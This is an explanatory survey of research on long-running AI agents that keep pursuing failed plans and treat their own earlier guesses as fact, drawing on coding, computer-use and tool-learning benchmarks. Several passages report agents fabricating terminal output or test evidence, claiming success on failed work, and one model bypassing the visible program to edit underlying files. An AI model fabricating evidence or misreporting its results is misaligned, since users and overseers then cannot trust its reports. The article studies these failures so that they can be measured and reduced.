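# How long-running AI agents persist with failed plans and rely on their own earlier text

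## What is a long-running agent, and what does it mean for one to persist with a failed plan?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces text to follow it. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. The model selects an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and then selects the next action. Companies and researchers use agents to repair software, operate websites and answer questions that need many searches. Over many steps, something can easily go wrong. An agent may detect the problem and recover, or it may show plan persistence, which means continuing an approach after the available evidence shows that it does not work.

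*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats tasks as long-horizon if they take tens of minutes to several hours of continuous work and produce more text than the model can read at once. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. They distinguish this from how much text a model can read and from whether a system retains information between steps or sessions. The number of steps in an actual run is a poor measure of a task's horizon, because an agent that persists with a failed plan makes its run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

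### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs its actions, manages what it reads and decides when it stops. It first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model responds with a final message to the user.

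Codex sends the complete prompt with every request, so the model can take step 3 into account at step 40 only if the prompt includes the relevant information. Codex also tries to keep the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. When a setting changes during a run, Codex where possible adds a message with the new setting and leaves the old message in place. As a side effect, a mistaken sentence stays in the record word for word, and the model rereads it before each later step.

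A model's context is everything it reads before a step. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results during a run. When the context nears the model's limit, the scaffold can replace older parts with a summary, often one the model writes itself. This is called compaction, and it is the main exception to the rule that old text stays in the context.

### What the environment returns and what the model writes

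Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, write each pass through the loop as a triple (r, a, o): the reasoning r, the action a, and the observation o, which is what the environment returns. The context grows by one triple per step, and two of its three items come from the model. By length the balance may differ, since one printed file can run longer than fifty of the model's remarks. Some formal accounts omit the reasoning. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, define the history before step t as

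h_t = (I, o_0, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where I is the instruction. For plan persistence the missing item matters a good deal, because guesses usually enter a run through the reasoning. Plans, reasoning, notes, summaries and claims about results together form the self-generated context.

In the following fictional run, a user asks an agent to find out why a test of an invoicing program fails and to fix the cause.

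| Step | The model writes | The environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test to see the failure. | Expected 107.00, got 100.00 |
| 2 | The 7% tax is missing. The program probably takes its tax rate from settings.ini. Plan: correct the rate there and rerun the test. Print the file. | tax_rate = 0 |
| 3 | The rate is zero. Change it to 0.07. | 1 line changed |
| 4 | Rerun the test. | Expected 107.00, got 100.00 |
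| 5 | The program may still hold the old settings in its cache. Clear the cache and rerun. | Cache cleared. Expected 107.00, got 100.00 |
| 6 | The program reads its tax rate from settings.ini, and the rate there is now correct, so the number format must be at fault. Write 7% and rerun. | Expected 107.00, got 100.00 |

Suppose the program actually reads the rate from a database, and settings.ini is left over from an older version. Searching the code for the file's name would have revealed this. Every line in the right-hand column is accurate. The error comes from a sentence in step 2 that contains the word "probably" and is repeated in step 6 without it. Nothing between the two steps justified dropping the word. The zero in the file was consistent with the guess but did not confirm it. The message "1 line changed" confirmed that the file had been edited, but nobody had checked whether the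 program used it.

The model's input includes labels that show where its text came from. Bolin explains that in Codex, reasoning and tool requests have their own item types, and a tool's output has another. These labels don't record whether a statement by the model was a guess, an inference, or something the agent had verified.

### Three behaviours and the evidence for each

Continuing a broken approach is plan persistence in the narrow sense. To establish it, an observer needs evidence against the approach, proof that this evidence was in the agent's context, and a later action that still relies on the approach. Wang and colleagues included a similar check in their protocol for annotating failed runs. The annotator records whether the agent used the contrary evidence, acknowledged it without acting on it, received it but never mentioned it, or never saw it. A finding of plan persistence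 is supported if the agent received the evidence and it had no effect, whether or not the agent acknowledged it, but not if the agent never saw it.

Reading an agent's logs doesn't settle whether the failed work itself makes the agent persist with a plan. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment to test this. The agent starts some trials with a ready-made history of searches that led nowhere, and others with a neutral history that has the same turn structure and about the same length. The experimenters then compare how often it switches strategy. If it switches less after the failed searches, the length of the history alone cannot be the reason.

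An agent treats its own text as fact when it acts on a claim that came from its own guess or misreading. To check for this, an observer traces the claim back to where it first appeared and looks for an observation that supports it. Later repetitions by the model do not count as further sources. Wang and colleagues separate two origins: fabrication, in which an agent asserts a fact or result that it never observed, and faulty integration, in which it misreads or drops an observation that was in its input. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) makes a related distinction between what an agent has stored and what it has evidence to claim, for agents whose memory outlasts a session. When an agent repeatedly retrieves and summarises an unsupported claim, the repetitions can look like corroboration.

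An agent can also fail to reopen its initial plan. This is the hardest behaviour to document because the evidence is something the agent didn't do. The observer has to state what the plan assumed (in the invoicing case, that settings.ini controls the tax rate), then check that the trajectory contains no action that could have exposed the assumption as false and no passage that weighs an alternative. The trajectory must also contain results that put the assumption in doubt, since a sound plan doesn't need reopening. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) includes a similar failure type, in which each action looks reasonable by itself but the agent doesn't validate or revise earlier assumptions, such as those about the working directory or its progress so far.

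The behaviours often occur together, as they do in the table, but each can occur alone. An agent that repeats the same download ten times after the server has reported that the file no longer exists is continuing a broken approach, even if it kept no notes and the download was never part of its original plan. An agent that reads "0 tests ran", writes "all tests pass" and finishes has treated its own text as fact, even though nothing failed afterwards. An agent that tries five different repairs, promptly dropping each one that fails, may still never check whether it is repairing the right program, and a search for repeated commands would not detect this.

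### Retrying and replanning

Retrying means attempting a step again, perhaps with a small change, while keeping the rest of the plan. Replanning means discarding or rewriting the plan. Steps 5 and 6 of the invoicing run are retries. The agent would have been replanning if it had searched the code to find out where the tax rate comes from, then planned a new repair based on what it found.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between tactical and strategic reasoning. In tactical reasoning, the agent assumes the plan is still valid and uses the context to work out how to carry out the current step. In strategic reasoning, it reviews the steps so far and decides whether the remaining ones should change. An agent can therefore take many varied actions without replanning.

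The right response to a failed step depends on why it failed. Liu and colleagues' control method represents a plan as a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the immediate goal on top, and it assigns one response to each diagnosis. If the fault is temporary, such as a brief network outage, the agent retries the step. If a prerequisite is missing, the method adds it to the top of the stack as a new goal to reach first. If the agent has divided the task wrongly, or the current path cannot progress, the method removes the current goal and returns to the one beneath it. Removing a goal changes only the plan, so any files the agent has deleted stay deleted, and the new plan has to start from the situation that earlier actions created.

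### Reasonable persistence, lack of skill and goal drift

Holding to a plan after a setback is often correct. Wan and colleagues distinguish local errors from global dead ends. A search query that is too narrow is a local error, and the agent should refine its terms rather than abandon the whole approach. A data service that has permanently shut down is a global dead end, and the agent should stop sending it requests. This classification depends on the actual situation, but an agent has only its observations, so a fair judgement of persistence has to use what was in the context at that step. In the invoicing run, the failed test at step 4 makes it less likely that settings.ini is the right file, but programs do cache their settings, so clearing the cache at step 5 is sensible. Step 6 is harder to defend, because searching the code would have taken so little effort. Where persistence begins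 is partly a matter of judgement, and two careful annotators could differ by a step or two.

Psychologists and economists have long studied escalation of commitment, in which people who are responsible for a losing investment continue to put money into it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of the same tendency in language models, describes the rational alternative as judging future investment apart from past cost. By that standard, an agent that has taken forty steps on an approach should not continue just because it has taken them, but it may have reason to continue because of what they produced. For example, finishing a half-completed database migration can take less work than starting over.

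Lack of skill can produce the same sequence of failed attempts. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes epistemic errors from competence errors. In an epistemic error, the agent ignores, forgets or misinterprets available information that it needed to avoid the mistake. In a competence error, the agent lacks the necessary knowledge, or chooses a reasonable strategy but cannot execute it. An agent that writes eight faulty versions of a difficult algorithm may have the right plan but lack the skill to carry it out. The distinction is less clear when a model cannot interpret an error message, because the message then gives it little reason to change course.

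Persisting with a failed plan also differs from goal drift, which Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) define in *Inherited Goal Drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from an original objective. In their simulated trading firm, an agent told to maximise profit receives messages pressing it to reduce emissions, and it has drifted if it starts to sacrifice profit to do so. An agent that persists with a failed plan still pursues the goal it was given, but in a way that won't achieve it. The two can overlap when an intermediate aim replaces the original goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the term "intrinsification" for cases where an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective. An agent that kept perfecting settings.ini and no longer ran the test would be close to that.

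### Why a failed run alone does not show plan persistence

A benchmark typically checks the final state, such as whether the tests pass. Zhao and colleagues accordingly use "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the outcome of a run. The same failure can have different causes. The agent may have lacked knowledge it needed, been blocked by something outside its control, run out of steps on a good plan, or dropped a plan that would have worked.

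Zhao and colleagues mark three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure; lock-in, after which they observe no correct recovery; and the first observable sign that something is wrong. The sign can come after lock-in. Until it appears, an agent that keeps working is extending a mistake but not disregarding evidence, so plan persistence can begin only after the sign. Because lock-in is also identified in hindsight, from the agent's failure to recover, the agent may still have been able to recover after that point.

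Success does not rule out plan persistence either. If the invoicing agent had spent thirty more steps on settings.ini before it searched the code and repaired the fault, the test would still have passed, and a score based on the final state would not have shown the delay.

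## When do coding agents go wrong, and what do they do next?

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and recorded when the decisive error occurred, when the run locked in, and when the first visible sign of trouble appeared. The decisive error usually came in the first quarter of the run. Most of the agents kept working after lock-in, and about a quarter of them spent most of their remaining steps fixing the wrong problem.

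### How Zhao and colleagues labelled the runs

The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a collection of 240 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has a written instruction, a prepared software environment and tests that check only the state the agent leaves behind. Zhao and colleagues paired seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three scaffolds. To compare the resulting 21 systems on the same tasks, they restricted the analysis to 89 tasks. That left 1,794 runs, 610 of them successful. About 71% of these runs came from collections published by other researchers, and the rest from new experiments.

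The analysis excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally. Infrastructure faults caused most of these, but an agent can also time out by repeating a failing approach. The exclusion may therefore hide some of the worst cases of persistence.

Claude Opus 4.6 first read each run and drafted the labels, with evidence for each. Two people then independently reviewed the complete run and settled every label. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for the cause of the error and at least 0.94 for the three points in time, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, both reviewers started from the same draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

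### An early error and a late sign

In half of the failed runs, the decisive error came by step 7, and half had locked in by about step 12. The first visible sign came at a median of about step 16 among the runs that had one. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

From these figures one might expect an agent to have about five steps in which to correct itself, the distance from 7 to 12. In fact the median recovery window, the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in, is a single step. Both results can be true because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Five invented runs illustrate this:

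| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 2 | step 14 | 12 |
| B | step 5 | step 12 | 7 |
| C | step 7 | step 8 | 1 |
| D | step 9 | step 9 | 0 |
| E | step 12 | step 13 | 1 |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 |

The real windows between the decisive error and lock-in were just as uneven. In 39% of the failed runs, both fell on the same step. In 44%, the window lasted three steps or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. An average recovery time would describe neither group well. It would also be hard to use, since a separate model that read the unfinished runs seldom detected a failure before lock-in.

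### A website built in the wrong directory

In one of the runs, an error went unnoticed for most of the task. GPT-5, working in the Terminus2 scaffold, had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2 the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed, but the terminal printed nothing. A successful change of directory also prints nothing, so the agent couldn't tell from the output whether the move had worked, but it assumed that it had.

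By step 6, which Zhao and colleagues mark as the point of lock-in, the agent was preparing a branch for its work. It then wrote every page of the site into /app, the directory where it had started, and saw no error for sixteen steps. At step 23 it tried to add the finished files to the repository, and Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

No result had contradicted the agent's inference before that message, so the sixteen steps of building do not count as plan persistence in the narrow sense. Running "git status" at step 3 would have exposed the mistake, because the command returns an error outside a repository.

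Even after lock-in, the work was probably not lost. Someone who noticed the problem at step 23 could presumably have copied the finished pages into the repository and carried on.

### What the decisive errors were

The wrong-directory run belongs to the most common category, false premises, in which the agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. This was the decisive error in 30.7% of the failed runs. The next most common were a gap in knowledge of the subject or a tool (24.0%) and neglect of a requirement in the instructions (14.9%). In 8.8% of the failed runs, the agent chose a reasonable strategy but could not execute it, and in another 8.8% something outside its control blocked it. Less common decisive errors were misreading output (4.4%), continuing despite contrary evidence (4.1%), and acting without first making a basic check (3.7%).

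Epistemic errors, which come from misusing available information, made up 57.9% of the total. They were the largest category in all 21 systems, and their share ranged from 44% to 80%.

The 4.1% figure covers only the step at which a run went wrong. Contrary evidence often arrives later, so the figure may understate how often coding agents disregard evidence. A false premise is also hard to distinguish from an ignored signal, as another of Zhao and colleagues' cases illustrates.

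In that run, a Gemini agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and set its access rights. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". This meant only that the system had no program of that name, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran a command that would create the folder without sudo and, only if that succeeded, use sudo to add a user group. The same error came back. It came from the second step, which ran only because the first had succeeded, so the folder already existed. The agent nevertheless wrote that it could not create directories there. It built the folder under its home directory, which was the wrong place, and finished by checking the access rights, which were correct.

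Zhao and colleagues classify this as a false premise. But from the second step on, the agent's context contained a result that implied the premise was false, so a different annotator might reasonably have called it misread output.

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, describes the same kind of failure at greater length in a case study. The study covers only one task, and the company calls the failed run extreme, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The task came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source software. A program ignored the user's chosen number format when exporting a table to a web page, and the correct fix added two lines of code.

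Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right file and tried to print it. The file was too long, so the terminal showed only the beginning and end, with a warning that the middle was missing. The agent then wrote that it had reviewed the code and that the relevant class inherited from BaseWriter, a class that did not exist. A few turns later it attributed a method to BaseWriter, then wrote out the method's full code as though it had read it. Its proposed repair depended on this invented method.

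The agent also made up terminal output in its reasoning and concluded from it that the line to change was 362, when it was actually 440. An error eventually led it to look up the correct line, and it admitted it had misunderstood the file but kept its repair. When the repaired code failed because a function received the wrong number of arguments, the agent briefly wondered whether it had misidentified the underlying object, but it didn't go back to check. In later messages it blamed the indentation of its edits and repeated that "the core logic of the fix is sound". It gave up after 39 turns, having modified 693 lines.

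Two other models worked on the same task. Claude Sonnet 4, like Gemini, assumed inheritance relationships that did not exist, but it investigated again when the program crashed and found the right repair, while Gemini kept its guess after the errors came in. GPT-5 noticed that part of the file was missing and read it before writing anything. All three models are from 2025, and one run each is weak evidence about which model is generally more careful.

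### After lock-in

Zhao and colleagues assigned each failed run to the behaviour that took up most of its steps after lock-in:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
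| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The second and fourth rows come closest to plan persistence. Together they cover 39% of the failed runs and 68% of the steps after lock-in. An agent that repeats the same approach continues an unsuccessful strategy. An agent that repairs the wrong problem recognises that something has gone wrong, but it retries many times without replanning. Each repair may be plausible, but they all follow from a mistaken diagnosis. Gemini's struggle with indentation is an example.

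The first row is harder to interpret because it could include agents that had finished a wrong solution and were running a last round of checks, without having seen any sign of the error. The share of failed runs that continued after lock-in (82%) therefore doesn't measure how often agents persist with failed plans.

Zhao and colleagues describe all steps after lock-in as wasted, although some of them may have been sensible on the evidence the agent had.

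Fabrication is more common than the last row shows, because it also occurred in runs with a different main behaviour. In total, 26% of the failed runs contained a claim of success with invented evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at lock-in or later, so it is more likely to be a response to failure than its original cause. A fabricated result also adds a false statement to the text that the agent later rereads.

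An earlier study, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), gives an idea of how often agents repeat the exact same action. It examined 120 runs by three program-repair agents, 40 from each, and labelled how every action related to the one before it. It defined a repetition as the same action with the same parameters and no new effect, such as rerunning a test without having changed the code.

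In RepairAgent, which uses the old model GPT-3.5, repetitions made up 11.3% of consecutive actions in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. The figures were 7.3% and zero for AutoCodeRover, and 1.3% and 0.5% for OpenHands. Bouzenia and Pradel also found agents writing one repair after another without testing any of them. In failed runs, RepairAgent often noted that the previous repair had failed and that it needed a new one, but did not say why the repair had failed. An action's result had no recognisable influence on the next action in 6.5% of cases in RepairAgent's failed runs, compared with 0.9% in its successful ones.

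The sample included only about ten successful runs per agent, and Bouzenia and Pradel make no causal claim. Repetition may lengthen a run that was going to fail anyway. Even in failed runs, exact repetition made up little of what the agents did. This fits the table above, where varied attempts to fix the wrong problem take more steps than repeating the same approach.

### Runs that recover

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes two runs that SWE-bench counts as solving the same task. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 reached a repair in 10 steps without a failed action, while OpenCode with GLM-5 needed 49 steps and failed and recovered several times.

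According to Zhao and colleagues, successful and failed runs differed in how agents responded to error signals. These signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones.

The difference is large, but part of it follows from how the comparison works. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any point counts. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first sign of the decisive error often appears after that. Most successful runs also contained an error, and an agent that ignores signs of an error is unlikely to succeed. The numbers are consistent with the view that responding to evidence helps agents recover, but they don't show how many failed runs would have succeeded if the agent had responded.

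Successful recoveries were also shorter, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit the length of a repair attempt and reconsider the diagnosis when they reach the limit. But harder problems also take longer to repair, so the difference doesn't show that a limit would have helped.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) also measured recovery but defined error differently. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs from SWE-bench, and 102 analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A mistake had to commit the agent to a decision, be wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and lead away from every path that could still solve the task. The second condition helps keep annotators from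 relying on hindsight, whereas Zhao and colleagues' notion of a decisive error depends on it.

After the first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never detected the mistake. For a rough comparison, if 71% of Zhao and colleagues' 610 successful runs and all 1,184 of their failed runs contained an error, then about 27% of their runs with an error ended in success. The two results are close even though the definitions differ, but the studies may share some runs because both drew on existing collections of terminal runs.

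Rahman and colleagues found that whether agents noticed their mistakes and recovered depended on the type of task. Agents repairing software often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because tests and error messages showed what they had missed. In the terminal tasks, which Rahman and colleagues class as computer use, agents more often noticed that something was wrong but remained stuck. These agents resemble the group in Zhao and colleagues' work that repairs the wrong problem, which suggests that noticing an error is of limited use to an agent that can't find its source.

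### Can hindsight find the decisive step?

Annotators who know that a run failed may pick out a step that looks like a mistake but made no difference. To test this, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from the intermediate steps of their own failed runs. For a given step t, they reconstructed the files and the context exactly as they had been, let the agent continue many times with the steps it had left, and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate estimates the prefix value,

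V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, B − t steps remaining),

where h_t is the history up to step t and B is the total number of steps allowed. The loss at step t is the drop Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

Suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts. A failed run begins with a value of 0.5 and ends at 0, so the drops minus any gains add up to 0.5. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. This definition doesn't require judging whether a step looks wrong, but it does depend on the agent and the number of steps it has left, because a stronger agent, or one with more steps left, might still succeed from the same position.

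Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed SWE-bench runs by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, restarting each run about 330 times. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. It was usually an ordinary action, such as reading a file. In the four runs they examined closely, the agent usually adopted a wrong diagnosis at the decisive step. In one of these, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to 0 in 32.

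This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that coding agents go wrong early, without relying on annotators. It also measures a point of no return, which their labels cannot do. Shen and colleagues place that point where they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success has fallen below 15% and stays there. It came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. Zhao and colleagues' median window of one step comes from different agents and tasks, so the two numbers don't conflict. But repeated restarts might have shown that some of Zhao and colleagues' agents still had a chance of success after lock-in.

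The restarts also cast doubt on how precisely anyone can identify a single decisive step. Shen and colleagues asked four models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 107 of the 162 steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still did not fall at five of the ten human-marked steps they tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually, with no single step accounting for at least half of the loss.

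These annotators looked for the first mistake, whereas Zhao and colleagues' annotators looked for the one that determined the outcome, so the result doesn't directly test Zhao and colleagues' labels. It is still a reason to treat a label such as "step 7" as approximate. High agreement between two annotators shows that they read a run in the same way, but they can agree on a step that didn't affect the outcome. Restarting also has limits. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it recovered the exact decisive step in only 28% of repetitions. Of the real restarts, 31% failed because the agent ran out of steps.

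### Newer models

The models in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025, and several generations have followed. No one appears to have repeated the full analysis on the newest models, but two experiments from 2026 cover parts of it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long agents continue after they have enough evidence to stop. They took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles that an agent could not remove by itself, such as a source folder that only an administrator could change. They specified in advance which observations would establish each obstacle. For the locked folder, the agent had enough evidence once the system had refused an edit and the agent had either checked who owned the folder or failed to change its permissions. A rule-based program then found the step in each run at which the agent had seen enough. This method comes closer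 to measuring plan persistence directly than a hindsight label does, because it establishes that the contrary evidence was in the agent's context.

Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs with such an obstacle, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average. Only 20.3% of the runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% continued to the 80-step limit. The agents could have ended a run honestly at any time, because they could mark their work as unverified when submitting it.

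The averages hide large differences between models. Kimi K2.5 used up all its steps in more than 70% of the runs, while the two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached the step limit and stopped about 11 calls after the evidence was sufficient. The two Qwen3-Coder models also rarely reached the limit, but this was because they tended to submit unverified work. Language-model agents therefore don't all persist to the same extent. The experiment also tests only persistence against an external obstacle, a locked folder, which may be easier for an agent to recognise than an error in its own diagnosis.

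In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied the other main pattern in Zhao and colleagues' data, errors that produce no visible sign. They gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. The ten models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

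The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, and the best, Opus 5.5, completed 67%. They typically submitted their work on a request once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. If the code already contained an undetected failure, the agents failed the next request about twice as often. Part of this increase is because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But when the agents attempted the same requests on the original developers' correct code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

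The agents seldom repaired their earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, they fixed between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. When they were told in a single message that verification had failed, but not what the fault was, they fixed between 28% and 60%. The models could thus repair many of the mistakes once they knew something was wrong.

Each request in this experiment opened a new conversation, so the agents could not reread their earlier reasoning or claims, but their mistakes remained in the code. When an agent opens a file it wrote earlier, the contents arrive as an observation from the environment, and nothing marks them as the agent's own unchecked work. Clearing the context does not remove these mistakes, because they are saved on disk rather than held in the context like the false belief in the wrong-directory run.

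## Do computer-use and other tool-using agents behave the same way?

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Like coding agents, they submit unchecked work, act on outdated information and sometimes continue with an approach that isn't working. It is less clear how often they persist with a failed plan, because no one appears to have located the decisive error and lock-in across many of their failed runs, as Zhao and colleagues did for coding agents. The most direct test of whether agents drop a belief that is no longer true uses an artificial set of tools, and its results differ sharply between models.

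### Agents that work through a screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 office and professional tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files a reimbursement claim by reading the company's rules, collecting receipts from an inbox, matching them with bank charges and filling in a form on an old web portal. The benchmark checks the final state against an average of 27 conditions per task. With up to 500 steps, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the partial credit. Many of its failed runs must therefore have contained a good deal of correct work.

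The researchers also classified what agents were doing in successive windows of five steps. Repetitive activity rarely exceeded 2%, but this doesn't measure how often computer-use agents persist with a failed plan. An agent that pursues a wrong plan in varied ways would fall under other headings, such as reading the screen or carrying out actions. Coding agents spent far more steps on varied repairs of the wrong problem than on exact repetition. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of the computer-use agents' activity. Since most runs failed, this suggests that the agents left many of their mistakes uncorrected, but it doesn't show whether they had seen any sign of them.

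The clearest candidate for plan persistence in *OSWorld 2.0* is a task in which the agent processes purchase orders while colleagues send chat messages that change the rules. While the agent is handling one request, a message replaces a rule it was following, and another then revises the budget and supplier restrictions. Once agents had built an early purchasing decision into their plan, they often did not fully correct it when later evidence called for a change. Some of this may be inattention rather than persistence, because an agent may miss a message altogether. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, missed one of the approvals. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change in this way during the run.

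Other failures can look like persistence in a log. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Several such misses in a row would look like the agent was repeating a failed action, even though each click was sensible given its latest screenshot.

In the reimbursement task, the agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted its claim without establishing that the entries were correct and the documents complete. A portal's acceptance of a form shows only that the form was submitted, just as the message "1 line changed" showed only that the invoicing agent had edited a file. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common each failure is.

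The two leading models in the failure analysis also got stuck in different ways. GPT-5.5 often bypassed the visible program and edited the underlying files, which could damage something the program needed. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the interface, and its failures looked more like long efforts that did not converge on a solution. When building an animated transition in a presentation, for example, it searched and edited by hand and ended up with pictures that only approximated the effect. It is hard to tell from the outcome whether it failed to replan or lacked the skill.

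An agent can also keep acting after it has succeeded. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, average 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, but it occasionally completed every subgoal and then carried on with irrelevant actions, sometimes for more than 50 steps. This failure to stop is different from persistence with a failed plan.

### Tools that change their meaning

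*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents revise what they have learned when it stops being true. It simulates a computer system with 28 tools. Each tool has a meaningless name, such as fn_d588, as do its parameters and output fields, so the agent has to learn what each tool does by calling it. If the agent supplies the wrong parameters, the error message lists the expected ones. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the session keep their ordinary names.

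Each session has five tasks, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID, with at most 100 actions per task. Toh and colleagues added three complications. Under "drift", seven of the 28 labels switch to different tools between tasks. Under random failure, each valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message. Under time windows, certain commands start a ten-action countdown, after which the environment resets. The table gives the share of sessions in which agents solved all five tasks, averaged over 15 models.

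| Condition | Sessions with all five tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% |
| Meaningless labels | 32% |
| Meaningless labels and drift | 23% |
| Meaningless labels and random failure | 26% |
| Meaningless labels and time windows | 19% |
| Meaningless labels and all three complications | 3% |

About two thirds of the fall from 93% to 3% occurs before any label changes its meaning, so that part reflects the difficulty of learning unfamiliar tools rather than a failure to give up old beliefs. Drift alone lowers the average by nine percentage points. The effect also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every task under drift, while several weaker models solved almost none even without it.

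In one run, Qwen 3.6 27B kept acting on an outdated belief about a tool. It had used the label fn_fc40 to search for files in an earlier task, but after drift changed the tool labels, fn_fc40 began to return empty results. The agent inferred that its search terms were wrong and tried other patterns, then speculated that the file's name might end in a number, and kept calling fn_fc40 in a loop of seven steps. An empty result could mean that no file matched or that fn_fc40 was no longer a file search, and the agent pursued only the first possibility. It could have checked the second by comparing the names of the output fields with those from its earlier, successful search, because in this benchmark those names stay with the tool when its label changes.

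To measure this behaviour more generally, Toh and colleagues counted calls to labels that drift had invalidated. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. These figures are only a rough guide to how long an agent holds on to a false belief, because some of the calls are unavoidable. Each task requires four tools and a quarter of the labels change, so on average one required tool has changed label since the previous task, and the agent has to try the old label to find out. The count may also include calls that an agent makes deliberately to learn what an old label now does. An agent that gives up early also makes fewer of these calls, even if it hasn't revised its beliefs.

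Toh and colleagues also asked how efficiently agents recover once they notice a change. Suppose an agent needs the file search, calls its old label A, and gets a network test instead. If its records place the network test at label B, it should call B next. Whatever tool answers there points to another label in the same way. Because the seven tools exchange labels in a single cycle, an agent with complete and current records finds the file search after six extra calls. Some tasks need none of the moved tools, so the expected cost per task is

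(1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls.

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n, and the fraction is the probability that all four required tools kept their labels.

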